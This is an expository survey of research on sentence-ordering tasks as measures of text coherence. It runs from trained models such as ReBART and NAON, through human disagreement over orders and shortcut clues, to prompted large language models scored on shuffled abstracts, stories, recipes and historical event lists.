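Basu Roy Chowdhury, Brahman and Chaturvedi (2021), in *Is Everything in Order?*, treated sentence ordering as a text generation task for an existing model, BART. Their system, ReBART, puts a numbered marker before each shuffled sentence, processes the whole text together and outputs the markers in the restored order. If the bicycle story arrives as C, A, D, B, with markers 1 to 4, the correct output is 2, 4, 1, 3. ReBART has access to the full text of every sentence when it chooses the order, whereas earlier encoders had mostly compressed sentences one at a time or in pairs.

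The model reached a tau of 0.76 on the NSF abstracts and 0.94 on the ROC stories, where it restored 82% of the stories perfectly. Unlike Logeswaran and colleagues' encoder, it is still sensitive to the order of its input, and it does better when the text is only lightly shuffled. It also still has trouble with long texts. On the film plots its tau was 0.77, but it restored only 26% of them perfectly.

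### Limiting the damage of early mistakes

Any system that chooses sentences one by one bases later choices on earlier ones, which may be wrong. In *Sentence Ordering with a Coherence Verifier*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2023) measured how much this affects BERSON, a 2020 pointer network that also uses BERT's predictions about pairs of sentences. BERSON restored an average of 57.6% of texts perfectly across four collections when it was given the correct preceding sentences at every step, as in training, and 49.6% when it had to rely on its own earlier choices.

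The proposed remedy, CoVer, is a separate model that reads a partial order and rates its coherence. At each step of the beam search, the pointer network proposes continuations, CoVer rates each resulting text from the beginning, and the search keeps the partial orders with the best combined scores. CoVer raised BERSON's average to 53.8%, which closed about half the gap to its average with perfect input. On the NeurIPS abstracts, the error rate fell from 7.7% to 4.0% in the first position and from 40.7% to 26.6% in the third, but rose slightly from the eighth position on.

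CoVer is trained on texts that a program damages by swapping one pair of sentences after another, on the assumption that each swap makes the text less coherent. Barzilay and Lapata had avoided comparing shuffled versions with each other because they did not know which was better. The reunion dinner example shows how the assumption can fail. Still, training on gradually damaged texts instead of randomly shuffled ones helped slightly, adding 1.5 to 2 percentage points of perfect matches.

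*Non-Autoregressive Sentence Ordering* describes a system called NAON that removes the chain of choices altogether. It predicts the sentence for every position at the same time, so the probability of an order becomes

P(o) = P(o₁ | S) × P(o₂ | S) × P(o₃ | S) × ...

No early mistake can mislead a later choice, but two positions may now claim the same sentence. These invented probabilities for the bicycle story show the problem:

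| Position | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

Choosing the best sentence in each row gives A C C D, which repeats C and omits B. NAON avoids this by taking the highest number in the whole table, 0.90, which puts A in position 1, and then deleting the row for position 1 and the column for A. Repeating this step puts D in position 4 and C in position 3, which leaves B for position 2. Training penalises the model when a position does not favour its correct sentence, and an extra penalty applies when a sentence does not favour its correct position. The extra penalty raised tau by only 0.01 to 0.02.

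### The missing first sentence

None of these systems is given the position of the first sentence. Chen and colleagues start a search from each sentence, Logeswaran and colleagues' decoder starts from a vector of zeros, and the others sort the sentences, write out the order or fill all the positions. Several of the papers report how often a model finds the opening sentence. On arXiv abstracts, the figure rose from 85% for Chen and colleagues' model to 96% for ReBART, compared with 23% for guessing.

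Gong and colleagues' network did not receive the first sentence, so a random guess has an average tau of 0 instead of 2/n, where n is the number of sentences. Their tau of 0.48 on the photo stories is far above 0, but it would be only slightly above chance (0.40) if the network had received the first sentence.

ReBART's 0.94 on ROC stories is not directly comparable with the 0.256 from 2017, partly because the texts differ. Li and Jurafsky used Wikipedia paragraphs of at least 16 sentences on any subject, while most of the trained models ordered five to nine sentences of a familiar type.

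### Published scores

The table gives the published tau and perfect match ratio for four of the collections. Chen et al. and Gong et al. reported the share of sentence pairs in the right order, from which tau can be calculated directly.

| Model | arXiv abstracts | NeurIPS abstracts | Photo stories | ROC stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2016 | 0.66 / 33% | – | – | – |
| Gong and colleagues, 2016 | 0.72 / 40% | – | 0.48 / 12% | – |
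| Logeswaran and colleagues, 2016 | – | 0.72 / – | – | – |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2020 | – | 0.81 / 33% | 0.60 / 20% | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2021 | – | 0.80 / 33% | 0.59 / 19% | 0.81 / 50% |
| ReBART, 2021 | 0.86 / 62% | 0.89 / 57% | 0.72 / 43% | 0.94 / 82% |
| BERSON with CoVer, 2023 | – | 0.86 / 51% | 0.66 / 33% | 0.89 / 72% |
| NAON with BART, 2023 | 0.87 / 63% | 0.92 / 61% | 0.87 / 56% | 0.97 / 89% |

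The table covers models trained specifically for this task, before researchers began asking general-purpose large language models to do it from instructions alone. Scores clearly rose over the long term, but small gaps mean little because reruns of the same method can give quite different results. Jia and colleagues reran the sorting method with its published settings and got a tau of 0.47 on the photo stories, against 0.56 in Zhu and colleagues' rerun and 0.60 in the original paper. Their rerun of BERSON on the NeurIPS abstracts restored 39% perfectly, while its developers had reported 48%.

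### What training on the task changes

Li and Jurafsky could treat a good reconstruction as a sign that a generator had learned coherence by learning to write. When a model is trained on shuffled texts instead, its score measures how well it learned to order sentences, and some of what it learned may be quite specific to the texts it was trained on. There is a separate dispute over whether this training teaches coherence at all.

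Some useful clues to sentence order are shallow. *Context is Key* notes that "first" often appears in the opening sentence and "finally" in the last. Gong and colleagues traced which words influenced one version of their network and found that "first" and "second" stood out. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that ReBART relies on similar stylistic patterns at the beginning and end of a text, since many abstracts open with phrases like "In this paper" and every ROC story names its main character in the first sentence.

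Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also tested ReBART on collections it had not trained on. After training on film plots, it reached a tau of 0.87 on NeurIPS abstracts, almost as high as the 0.89 it reached after training on those abstracts. After training on ROC stories, it scored 0.54 on photo stories, but only 0.12 on NeurIPS abstracts and 0.03 on film plots, which is close to guessing. The researchers attribute the poor results to the fixed length and simple language of the ROC stories. Fixed length cannot be the whole reason, because the photo stories also have exactly five sentences, and a model trained on them scored 0.77 on the NeurIPS abstracts.

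BART's general training included putting shuffled sentences back in order. The same marker method restored 82% of the ROC stories perfectly when built on BART, but 65% when built on T5, a similar generator that was not trained on this task beforehand. The two models differ in other ways, so the earlier training may not explain the whole gap.

Results from a method without training would help show how much training adds. Golestani, Razavi and Faili tested one on the ROC stories in *A New Sentence Ordering Method Using BERT Pretrained Model* (2021). Their program compares ready-made sentence vectors and picks the order in which neighbouring sentences are most alike. They report a tau of 0.56, but similarity cannot distinguish an order from its reverse, a weakness Li and Jurafsky's word vectors shared. On its own, it should therefore give an average tau of about 0. The extra information must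 have come from somewhere else, perhaps from test stories that reached the program unshuffled. Their simpler search, which keeps the input's first sentence first, scored 0.50, not far above the 0.40 expected from guessing the rest of the order if that sentence were the true opening.

A second version of ReBART gives the clearest sign that ordering and writing had become separate skills. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained BART on the same shuffled texts, but had it write out the full sentences in the right order instead of the markers. This version had a tau of 0.85 on the ROC stories, compared with 0.94 for the original, and 0.53 on the NSF abstracts, compared with 0.76. On the longer texts, it also wrote words that were not in the input.

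## Does restoring the order show coherence? The objections of 2021 and after

BART's results suggest that ordering sentences and writing them can be separate skills. If so, an ordering score may measure something much narrower than the ability to write a coherent text. As scores rose, researchers also questioned what the test measures. The oldest objection predates the neural models and concerns which order counts as correct.

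### Texts with several good orders

In *Inferring Strategies for Sentence Ordering in Multidocument News Summarization*, Barzilay, Elhadad and McKeown (2002) asked ten people to each arrange ten sets of sentences into readable texts. Each set had about nine sentences, taken from two or three news articles on the same event. Of the 100 resulting orders, only three repeated an order that someone else had chosen for the same set. All the participants were satisfied with their orders, and the researchers read all 100 and found them acceptable.

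The article prints the orders that ten people chose for one set of ten sentences, so the tau between any two orders can be calculated. The average across all pairs is 0.59, and the lowest is 0.16. No two orders are identical, so if a test used one person's order as the correct answer, the other nine people would all have a perfect match ratio of 0 and mostly middling taus.

Still, most orders are bad. Fifty people who ordered one text of eight sentences produced only 21 different orders, out of 40,320 possible. The good orders also have features in common. All ten printed orders began with the same sentence, and sentences about the same subject usually stayed together. Sentences A and J were neighbours in all ten, though J came before A in six and after it in four.

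The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for paragraph reconstruction. Its sentences came from different articles, and the researchers removed connecting words and replaced phrases such as "the President" with a name so that participants could not use them as clues. An ordinary paragraph keeps these clues, and its author wrote the sentences to fit together.

Madnani, Passonneau and colleagues (2007), in *Measuring Variability in Sentence Ordering for News Summarization*, came closer to that situation. They took nine 100-word news summaries, each by a single writer, and asked 18 people to make them as coherent as possible by moving sentences. Six people saw each summary in the writer's order, six in a random order and six in an order produced by a program. The instructions said that a summary might need no changes. Yet only two of the six people who saw one five-sentence summary in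 its original order left the last sentence at the end.

People who started from a random order ended up much further from the writer's order than people who started from the original. The tau between the writer's order and the group's average order was 0.53 lower for the random-start group. Some of the variety may therefore come from people stopping at the first tolerable order, rather than from many orders being equally good. Madnani and colleagues suggest that a timed reading comprehension test could settle which orders are better.

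Lapata proposed two ways to allow for several good orders. The simpler one is to calculate tau against several people's orders and report the average. But a program that returned one of the ten printed orders would average only about 0.63, even with that order among the references. The other is to use one reference order but count an inversion as less than 1 if the references disagree about that pair. In the printed set, five people put sentence B before G and five did the reverse, so swapping them would lower the score only slightly. Moving D from first place would count in full, because everyone put it there. This second method comes closer to what readers accept, but Lapata only sketched it. Both methods also need several people to order every test text, which would remove much of the task's cost advantage.

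Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, avoided the problem by not using sentences. Their benchmark, OrderProbe, consists of 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A well-known Chinese expression of this kind, with characters meaning "draw", "snake", "add" and "feet", refers to spoiling something by overdoing it. Each expression has one conventional order, and language experts removed any whose characters could be rearranged into another established expression. A model has to recover the right order from each of the 23 wrong ones, which makes 81,489 test items.

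A random guess among the other 23 orders would be right 4.3% of the time. Twelve language models, tested between October 2025 and January 2026, recovered between 12% and 31% of the original orders when they answered directly. Most did better when asked to reason first, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 20% to 62%. On Korean expressions, whose syllable blocks carry less meaning on their own than Chinese characters, the average was under 6%. Newer models may do better.

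OrderProbe makes exact scoring fair, but it does not test discourse coherence, because people have memorised the order of a set phrase and there are no sentences to connect. A less drastic way to make exact scoring fair is to keep only texts whose steps have a strict order, such as some recipes.

The fact that sentences can have several good orders matters less when judging weak models than strong ones. A tau of 0.256 on Wikipedia paragraphs cannot come mainly from acceptable alternatives, since people who order sentences freely agree with one another much more closely than that. But when a model restores nine stories out of ten, some of its remaining errors may be orders that readers would accept, and a small lead over another model may only show that it predicts the author's order more often.

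### Clues that give shuffling away

Laban and colleagues objected to training models on the test. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to tell Wall Street Journal articles from shuffled copies. Training took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor, and the model then picked the original in 97.8% of pairs, about as often as human readers. They doubt that it learned to judge coherence in so little time, and think it most likely learned features that reveal shuffling. They did not identify any such features, so this part of their case depends on how poorly other trained models do outside the test.

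They proposed giving the test only to models that have never trained on shuffled text. This rules out models trained to order sentences and also BART, whose general training included shuffled sentences. Li and Jurafsky's generators would qualify.

Some general-purpose models did well under this rule. The medium version of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, picked the original Wall Street Journal article in 91.2% of pairs, close to the 93% scored by the best earlier model trained on the task. The large version scored only 73.2% on the same articles, so the results don't consistently support Laban and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are better at modelling coherence.

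They then made the test harder by shuffling blocks of consecutive sentences instead of single sentences. With blocks of two, the bicycle story could become C D A B: "The mechanic there found a nail in the tyre. He patched the hole in ten minutes. Mara's bicycle had a flat tyre. She wheeled it to the shop on Elm Street." Two of the three original joins survive. In a text of 20 sentences, shuffling single sentences breaks about 18 of the 19 joins, but shuffling blocks of five breaks at most three. To identify the shuffled text, a model has to detect that its parts are in the wrong order.

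The table shows how often medium GPT-2 and human readers picked the original text:

| Sentences per block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers, Wall Street Journal | 97.5% | 94.5% | 93.0% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-2, Wall Street Journal | 95.3% | 91.4% | 89.5% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| GPT-2, US legislation | 98.7% | 98.0% | 96.9% | 95.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-2, Reddit stories | 89.5% | 76.9% | 66.1% | 59.1% | 53.8% |
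| GPT-2, average of the three | 94.5% | 88.8% | 84.2% | 80.8% | 77.9% |

Laban and colleagues summarise this as a fall from 94% to 78% for the model while readers stay near 95%. These figures cover different texts, because the readers saw only the Wall Street Journal articles. On those articles, GPT-2 fell by ten points, and its gap to the readers grew from about two points to nine. Most of the fall in its average comes from the Reddit stories, where it ended close to chance. Readers might have done worse on these too, since reordering may disrupt a rambling personal story less than a news report. Larger blocks also made the task harder for people, who needed about 40% more time for blocks of three to five sentences than for smaller ones.

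Even so, the gap on news articles suggests that GPT-2 relied heavily on how neighbouring sentences join, because block size mainly changed the number of joins that shuffling broke. In paragraph reconstruction, a model with this weakness would tend to put long stretches of correctly ordered sentences in the wrong places.

Keeping shuffled text out of training does not remove every shortcut. A generator still learns from ordinary text that "finally" tends to come late, and a large one may have been trained on the test paragraph itself. Many of the clues are legitimate, though, because writers use pronouns, time words and connectives to link sentences. A model that responds to them is detecting part of what makes a text coherent, but it may be able to score high on single-sentence shuffles with those clues alone.

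### Faults that shuffling does not produce

A shuffled paragraph consists of good sentences in a bad order. Suppose instead that a generator wrote this version of the bicycle story: "Mara's bicycle had a flat tyre. She wheeled it to the shop on Elm Street. The mechanic there found nothing wrong with the tyre. He patched the hole in ten minutes." The sentences are in the best available order and the pronouns are clear, but the text still makes no sense.

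Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Coherence Modeling*, tested whether models that detect shuffling can also judge the output of real systems. They trained five coherence models to tell Wall Street Journal articles from shuffled copies: three versions of the entity grid, Xu and colleagues' pair classifier, and a "unified" neural model from 2019 that combines syntax, topic and the relations between sentences. They then applied these models, without further training, to machine translations and automatic summaries of news.

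For translation, each model scored 20,680 pairs, each made up of a human translation and a machine translation of the same document, and was right when it scored the human one higher. Three people separately compared samples of the translations and mostly agreed that the human ones were more coherent. For summaries, the researchers measured how closely the models' rankings agreed with those of human judges, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The last column of the table covers summaries made of sentences copied from several articles, where sentence order matters most.

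| Model | Picks the original over a shuffled copy | Picks the human over the machine translation | Agreement with judges on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 81.6% | 51.8% | 0.52 |
| Neural entity grid | 84.4% | 54.8% | 0.70 |
| Neural entity grid with word meanings | 88.5% | 49.3% | 0.57 |
| Pair classifier | 91.8% | 48.7% | 0.38 |
| Unified model | 93.2% | 43.4% | 0.35 |

None of the models did much better than guessing on translations, and the unified model did worse. Mohiuddin and colleagues describe the correlation between the shuffle test and real uses as weak, but in these columns it is negative. Kendall's tau between the five models' ranking on shuffled articles and their ranking on translations is −0.8, and for summaries it is −0.6. Five models are too few to show that training on shuffled text does harm, but there is no sign here that a better score on the shuffle test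 makes a model more useful.

The researchers point out that translation systems mostly work sentence by sentence, so two translations of a document have their sentences in the same order. Models that have learned only to detect a wrong order therefore have no difference in order to detect. The researchers then retrained the models on pairs of human and machine translations. The unified model's score rose from 43.4% to 77.4%, which suggests that its training examples, rather than its design, had limited its performance.

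However, the new training has the same weakness as the old. A model that learns to tell human from machine translations may learn the marks of machine translation instead of coherence. One of the translations shown to the judges had untranslated words and garbled grammar, flaws that have little to do with how sentences connect. The models also did poorly when retrained to pick the next message in a dialogue from 100 candidates. On a collection of technical support chats, the best model ranked the right message first 18% of the time, compared with 76% for the best system in a public competition that used a slightly different selection of the same chats.

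Maimon and Tsarfaty (2025), in *A Novel Computational Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment*, use the linguist Tanya Reinhart's 1980 theory to explain which parts of coherence shuffling doesn't test. For Reinhart, a coherent text must meet three conditions. Its sentences must link to each other, for example through pronouns or connectives (cohesion). It must be possible for all of them to be true in the same world (consistency), and they must bear on the topic (relevance). The faulty bicycle story fails on consistency. If it ended with "He is a great musician", it would fail on relevance.

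Maimon and Tsarfaty trained a language model on five tasks that together cover these conditions: restoring the order of five-sentence stories, finding the relation between two sentences, linking noun phrases, detecting contradictions and spotting a sentence that does not belong. They then trained the model to predict how readers had rated the coherence of two collections of texts. One contains real emails, reviews and online answers, and the other contains stories written by GPT-3.

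| Earlier training | Real texts: correct rating | Generated stories: correct rating |
|---|---|---|
| None of the five tasks | 56.3% | 34.8% |
| Three unrelated language tasks | 52.8% | 36.8% |
| All five coherence tasks | 76.4% | 62.3% |

The test included only 75 generated stories, so that result is uncertain by about 11 points either way, but the gain is much larger than that. Each of the five tasks, including sentence ordering, improved predictions on its own, and adding more tasks generally helped. This is some of the best evidence that ordering is related to coherence as readers judge it, and also that it covers only part of it. Training on all five tasks together also improved ordering, raising the share of stories the model restored perfectly from 75.7% to 83.8%.

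Other researchers have built tests that target incoherent sentences directly. In *DECOR*, Zhang, Diaz and colleagues (2024) ask a model to detect an incoherent sentence in an essay by a learner of English, explain the problem and rewrite the sentence. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for Text Incoherence Detection*, Nguyen, Le and McAuley look for sentences that conflict with the rest of a document, with AI-generated text in mind.

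De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, tested six open language models on 25 pairs of nearly identical short stories, most of which came from psychological studies of reading. In one pair, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years in the first story and never worries about her diet in the second, and in both she later orders a cheeseburger and fries. The sentences are in a sensible order in both stories, so restoring their order would not reveal the contradiction in the first.

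On average, all six models gave the decisive sentence a lower probability in the contradictory story. A simple classifier using a model's internal activations could tell the two versions apart 80% to 96% of the time at the end of that sentence, but only 60% to 82% of the time at the end of the story.

The models' own ratings of each story's coherence, on a scale from 1 to 7, were much less reliable. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the coherent stories an average of 6.47 and the contradictory ones 4.61. Qwen2.5 7B gave them averages of 6.63 and 6.61. Two models that reason before answering did not solve this, and one of them sometimes flagged harmless details as problems.

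The internal reaction may also have been to surprise rather than incoherence. De Langis and colleagues used a third version of the stories that added an explanation, for example that Joan had mixed Mary up with somebody else at a party, so Mary was never a vegetarian. The cheeseburger is still unexpected, but the story is coherent again. Classifiers separated these stories from the contradictory ones only 41% to 64% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A score based on sentence probability would have the same trouble with a story about a mechanic who finds a fish hook in a tyre.

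The models were also more sensitive to events that clash with general knowledge, such as a rainstorm in the desert, than to characters who act against their described nature. Human reading times showed no such difference. The study shows that a model can register a fault in a text and still fail to report it. However, the study is small, its largest models date from 2024, and it included none of the leading commercial systems, so it does not establish what current models can do.

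### From ordering sentences to writing them

A generator that orders sentences by its own probabilities also writes with them. If it restores paragraphs much better than chance, those probabilities must reflect some of the connections between sentences, such as who "she" refers to or what has to happen before a hole can be patched. Some of this skill should therefore carry over to its writing. ReBART's results showed that this inference is weaker for a model trained specifically on ordering.

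Ordering also leaves out much of a writer's work. The human author has already decided what to say, kept the facts consistent and left out what is irrelevant, so a good order is guaranteed to exist. A generator starting from nothing has to do all this itself, and every sentence it writes becomes part of the context for the next. In Li and Jurafsky's 2017 comparison, a classifier identified generated text more easily when the generators wrote three sentences than when they wrote one. A model could restore every paragraph in a test set and still contradict, two pages into its own story, an earlier statement that Mary is a vegetarian.

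A model's judgments can also conflict with what it produces. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models produced examples for a concept and then judged their own examples. The disagreement score runs from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as random answers would give), and it ranged from 0.02 to 0.64 across models and subjects. At 0.64, a model contradicted itself in about a third of cases. The experiment tested concepts, not the coherence of texts, but it is a reason not to assume that a model writes as well as it judges, or the reverse.

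A low ordering score doesn't prove that a generator writes incoherently either. The score may be low because of search errors, because the paragraph has several good orders, or because the generator had trouble with the answer format. To find out how closely the ability to restore order is related to the ability to write coherently, researchers would need to have many unrelated generators both restore paragraphs and write their own, and ask readers to rate the results.

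## Large language models asked to restore order, 2023-2026

A tester can now give a large language model shuffled sentences and ask for the right order. This requires neither training nor access to the model's probabilities, so it works even with commercial models that return only text.

In Li and Jurafsky's protocol, a separate program used beam search to assemble the order from a given first sentence. A prompted model prints the whole order itself, one sentence label at a time. It is usually not told which sentence comes first, so a random guess has an average tau of 0. Without beam search, the model has to continue from any wrong label it prints, though it can work out the order in its reasoning beforehand. It may also drop a sentence or list one twice, because its output isn't constrained to include each sentence exactly once.

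Prompting a model also measures something slightly different from its probabilities. The models that de Langis and colleagues tested gave a contradictory sentence a lower probability, yet some rated the contradictory story as coherent as the consistent one. Similarly, a model might put a paragraph's sentences in a bad order even though it would give the author's order a higher probability.

### Seven collections and a dozen models

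In *BeDiscovER*, Li and Carenini (2025) tested a dozen models on seven familiar collections: four of scientific abstracts, two of five-sentence stories and one of film plots. Their benchmark has five tasks and covers 16 languages, but all the texts for the ordering task are in English. They used between 377 and 898 test texts from each collection and averaged the results of three runs.

One prompt puts a numbered tag around each sentence and asks the model to reorder the sentences "to form a coherent paragraph", returning only the tags. ReBART produced the same kind of list, but only after training on thousands of shuffled texts. The scores measure how closely the answer matches the author's order, so a model loses marks for a different order even if it is coherent, as the prompt asked.

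Most of the models can write out their reasoning before they answer. The two strongest were DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, run at a setting that allows long reasoning. GPT-4o-mini is an older OpenAI model without such reasoning. The table shows the share of texts that each model restored perfectly, next to the published results of two trained ordering models.

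| Collection | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini, high effort | ReBART (trained) | NAON with BART (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAN abstracts | 37.2% | 64.8% | 66.3% | 73.5% | 73.9% |
| arXiv abstracts | 30.2% | 46.6% | 55.0% | 62.4% | 62.6% |
| NeurIPS abstracts | 22.8% | 56.8% | 58.6% | 57.0% | 61.2% |
| NSF abstracts | 10.5% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 29.7% | 30.6% |
| ROC stories | 47.3% | 77.1% | 75.7% | 81.9% | 89.1% |
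| Photo stories | 25.6% | 36.4% | 35.0% | 43.2% | 55.6% |
| Film plots | 14.3% | 23.8% | 23.0% | 25.8% | – |

NAON scored highest wherever it has a result, and ReBART scored highest on the film plots. The gap is small on the NeurIPS abstracts, where the test set has only 377 texts and a score near 58% is uncertain by about five points either way. On the ROC stories the uncertainty is about three points, so NAON's lead is real, but the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini could be chance.

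The trained models had a big advantage because they were tested on the same collection they were trained on. When ReBART was trained on ROC stories and tested on abstracts, it did little better than guessing. The prompted models had no such training and used one set of weights for all seven collections, which may partly explain their weaker results on photo stories. Many of those stories have several sensible orders, and training on the collection can teach a model which one its writers tend to choose.

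Reasoning did not help consistently. GPT-5-mini restored 2 to 8 percentage points more texts perfectly at high effort than at low effort, but produced five to twelve times as much output. Reasoning first raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 43.6% to 59.9% on the ROC stories. The larger Qwen3-32B gained less than four points on the same stories and did slightly worse with reasoning on all four collections of abstracts.

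Long texts remained difficult. Li and Carenini found no perfect reconstruction of any text longer than 17 sentences. They don't name the model in this analysis, but it is probably GPT-5-mini, which they use in the analyses of their other tasks. The model put about 15% of the sentences in these texts in their exact position, compared with 30% to 40% for ReBART on texts of similar length.

These results date from November 2025, and GPT-5-mini was not OpenAI's strongest model even then, so the table does not show how well the best models of late 2026 can restore sentence order.

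### Right order, wrong place

Li and Carenini report positional accuracy, which is harsh on long texts, and a skip bigram match rate. A skip bigram is an ordered pair of items with any number of other items between them. They give no formula, but the name suggests that the rate is the same as Rouge-S, the share of sentence pairs in the right order.

The weakest model's results are consistent with the skip score being the share of correctly ordered pairs, in which case tau is twice the skip score minus 1. Qwen3-0.6B, without reasoning, performed close to chance on the ROC stories. It restored 1.2% of them perfectly and put 22.8% of the sentences in the right place, compared with 0.8% and 20% for blind guessing. Its skip score was 52.5%, and blind guessing would average 50% under that definition.

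Qwen3-32B scored much lower on positional accuracy than on skip score. On the AAN abstracts, without reasoning, it put 74.6% of the sentences in their exact position but had a skip score of 92.9% (a tau of 0.86), meaning that only about 7% of the sentence pairs were inverted. The gap was larger on the film plots, which are much longer, where its positional accuracy was 30.4% and its skip score 82.7%.

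Converting the skip scores to tau also makes the comparison with ReBART more favourable to the prompted models. These are the figures for GPT-5-mini at high effort:

| Collection | Positional accuracy | Skip score | Tau implied by the skip score | ReBART's published tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | 69.8% | 91.9% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| NeurIPS abstracts | 78.6% | 95.2% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| NSF abstracts | 35.5% | 81.2% | 0.62 | 0.76 |
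| ROC stories | 87.3% | 95.9% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Photo stories | 58.2% | 82.7% | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Film plots | 40.1% | 87.9% | 0.76 | 0.77 |

GPT-5-mini came within about 0.02 of ReBART on four of the six collections. It did poorly on the NSF abstracts but much better on the film plots, which are longer, so length alone does not explain the poor result. A possible reason is that plot events have a natural sequence, while a grant abstract may list several aims that could come in any order. ReBART could learn the usual arrangement of such abstracts from its training texts.

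DeepSeek-R1 restored slightly more of the film plots perfectly than GPT-5-mini did, 23.8% against 23.0%, but its skip score was only 58.9%, which implies a tau of 0.18. Its imperfect answers had about 46% of their pairs in the right order and 5 or 6% of their sentences in the right place. Random orders would do about as well. Li and Carenini do not comment on this. A model that restores about a quarter of the plots perfectly should do better than chance on the others, so something may have gone wrong with its longer answers. The perfect match ratio alone would have hidden the problem, as it did for the bigram model on finance reports in 2004.

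Li and Carenini conclude that large reasoning models have a good grasp of textual coherence. The ordering results support this for short texts, but the benchmark's relation-labelling results limit the claim. GPT-5-mini correctly named the relation between two passages, such as cause or contrast, 36% to 57% of the time, depending on the theory behind the labels. The best trained system scored 65% to 83%. A model can evidently put sentences in order without being able to label how they connect, though unfamiliar labelling conventions may explain some of the gap.

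Models that ordered sentences well also tended to map the structure of dialogues well, with a correlation of 0.98 across seven data points. Three of the points are different sizes of Qwen3 and two are GPT-5-mini at different settings, so the correlation may only mean that stronger models do better in general.

### Answers with missing sentences

Prompted models sometimes return too few or too many sentences, as the neural networks of 2018 to 2020 did. Li and Carenini found almost no answers of the wrong length on the ROC stories, except from the smallest models. On the film plots, Qwen3-32B returned the wrong number of sentences 15% of the time without reasoning and 22% of the time with it. GPT-5-mini did so 9% of the time at low effort and 0.7% of the time at high effort. These counts exclude answers such as A B B D, which have the right length but repeat one sentence and omit another.

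An answer that leaves out a sentence can score very differently depending on the metric. Suppose a model restores the bicycle story as A C D, omitting B. Only A is in the correct position, so positional accuracy is 1/4. But all three pairs of sentences in the answer are in order, so tau calculated from those sentences alone is a perfect 1.

Anika and Miah (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, tested language models on shuffled recipes. They chose recipes because the order of cooking steps affects the result, which makes it fairer to compare answers with a single correct order. They started with 5,000 Food.com recipes of six to eight steps. A language model removed those with interchangeable steps, such as cutting onions and cutting potatoes, leaving 1,740. They used 1,700 for testing and the other 40 as worked examples in the prompt.

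They tested five fairly small models, with no examples, three examples or five. Five examples helped no more than three.

| Model | No examples: positional accuracy | No examples: tau | Three examples: positional accuracy | Three examples: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
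| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.79 |

Every model had a much higher tau than positional accuracy. Anika and Miah take this to mean that the models often get the relative order right while misplacing individual steps. That is probably true, but some of the figures cannot come from complete answers. With three examples, Gemma 2 had a tau of 0.90 and 38% of its steps in the wrong place. An eight-step recipe has 28 pairs of steps, so a tau of 0.90 means an average of 1.4 inversions. Each inversion can put at most two steps out of place, so at most 2.8 steps, or 35%, can be misplaced. The limit is lower for shorter recipes, and rounding does not account for the difference.

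The most likely explanation is that some answers omitted or repeated steps, which lowered positional accuracy but had less effect on tau. If so, the tau values in the table are somewhat too high. This would not change which models did well, but testers who report tau for a prompted model should also state how many answers were incomplete and how the score handled them.

Anika and Miah also measured how scores changed with recipe length and the amount of shuffling. With three examples, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.73 on six-step recipes to 0.56 on eight-step ones. Gemma 2 was nearly always right when the shuffle had hardly moved the steps, but its accuracy dropped to about 0.4 on the most thoroughly shuffled recipes. ReBART had the same weakness. A model that tends to keep sentences in the order it receives them will score higher on lightly shuffled texts, so the way a test shuffles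 its texts can affect the results.

### Longer lists and a random baseline

Two other studies used longer lists. In the first, *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) wanted to know whether a financial analyst can rely on an instruction such as "use only information from before 2016". They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort twentieth-century events by date instead of ordering sentences. Beforehand, they asked the model for each event's year and kept only the events it dated correctly, so that a missing fact could not cause a wrong order.

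They ran 20 trials for each list length. The last column of the table follows from tau and the number of pairs.

| Events in the list | Perfect orders | Kendall's tau | Inverted pairs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.88 | 0.6 of 10 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.88 | 2.7 of 45 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.87 | 12 of 190 |
| 50 | 0% | 0.81 | 116 of 1,225 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.66 | 842 of 4,950 |

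The share of perfect orders fell from 45% for five events to zero for 20, while tau hardly changed. The model inverted about 6% of the pairs at each length in this range. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the list length, so the same error rate produces 19 times as many inversions in a list of 20 as in a list of five. A falling perfect match ratio is therefore not evidence that a model judges individual pairs less well in longer lists. The error rate rose only at 50 events and especially at 100.

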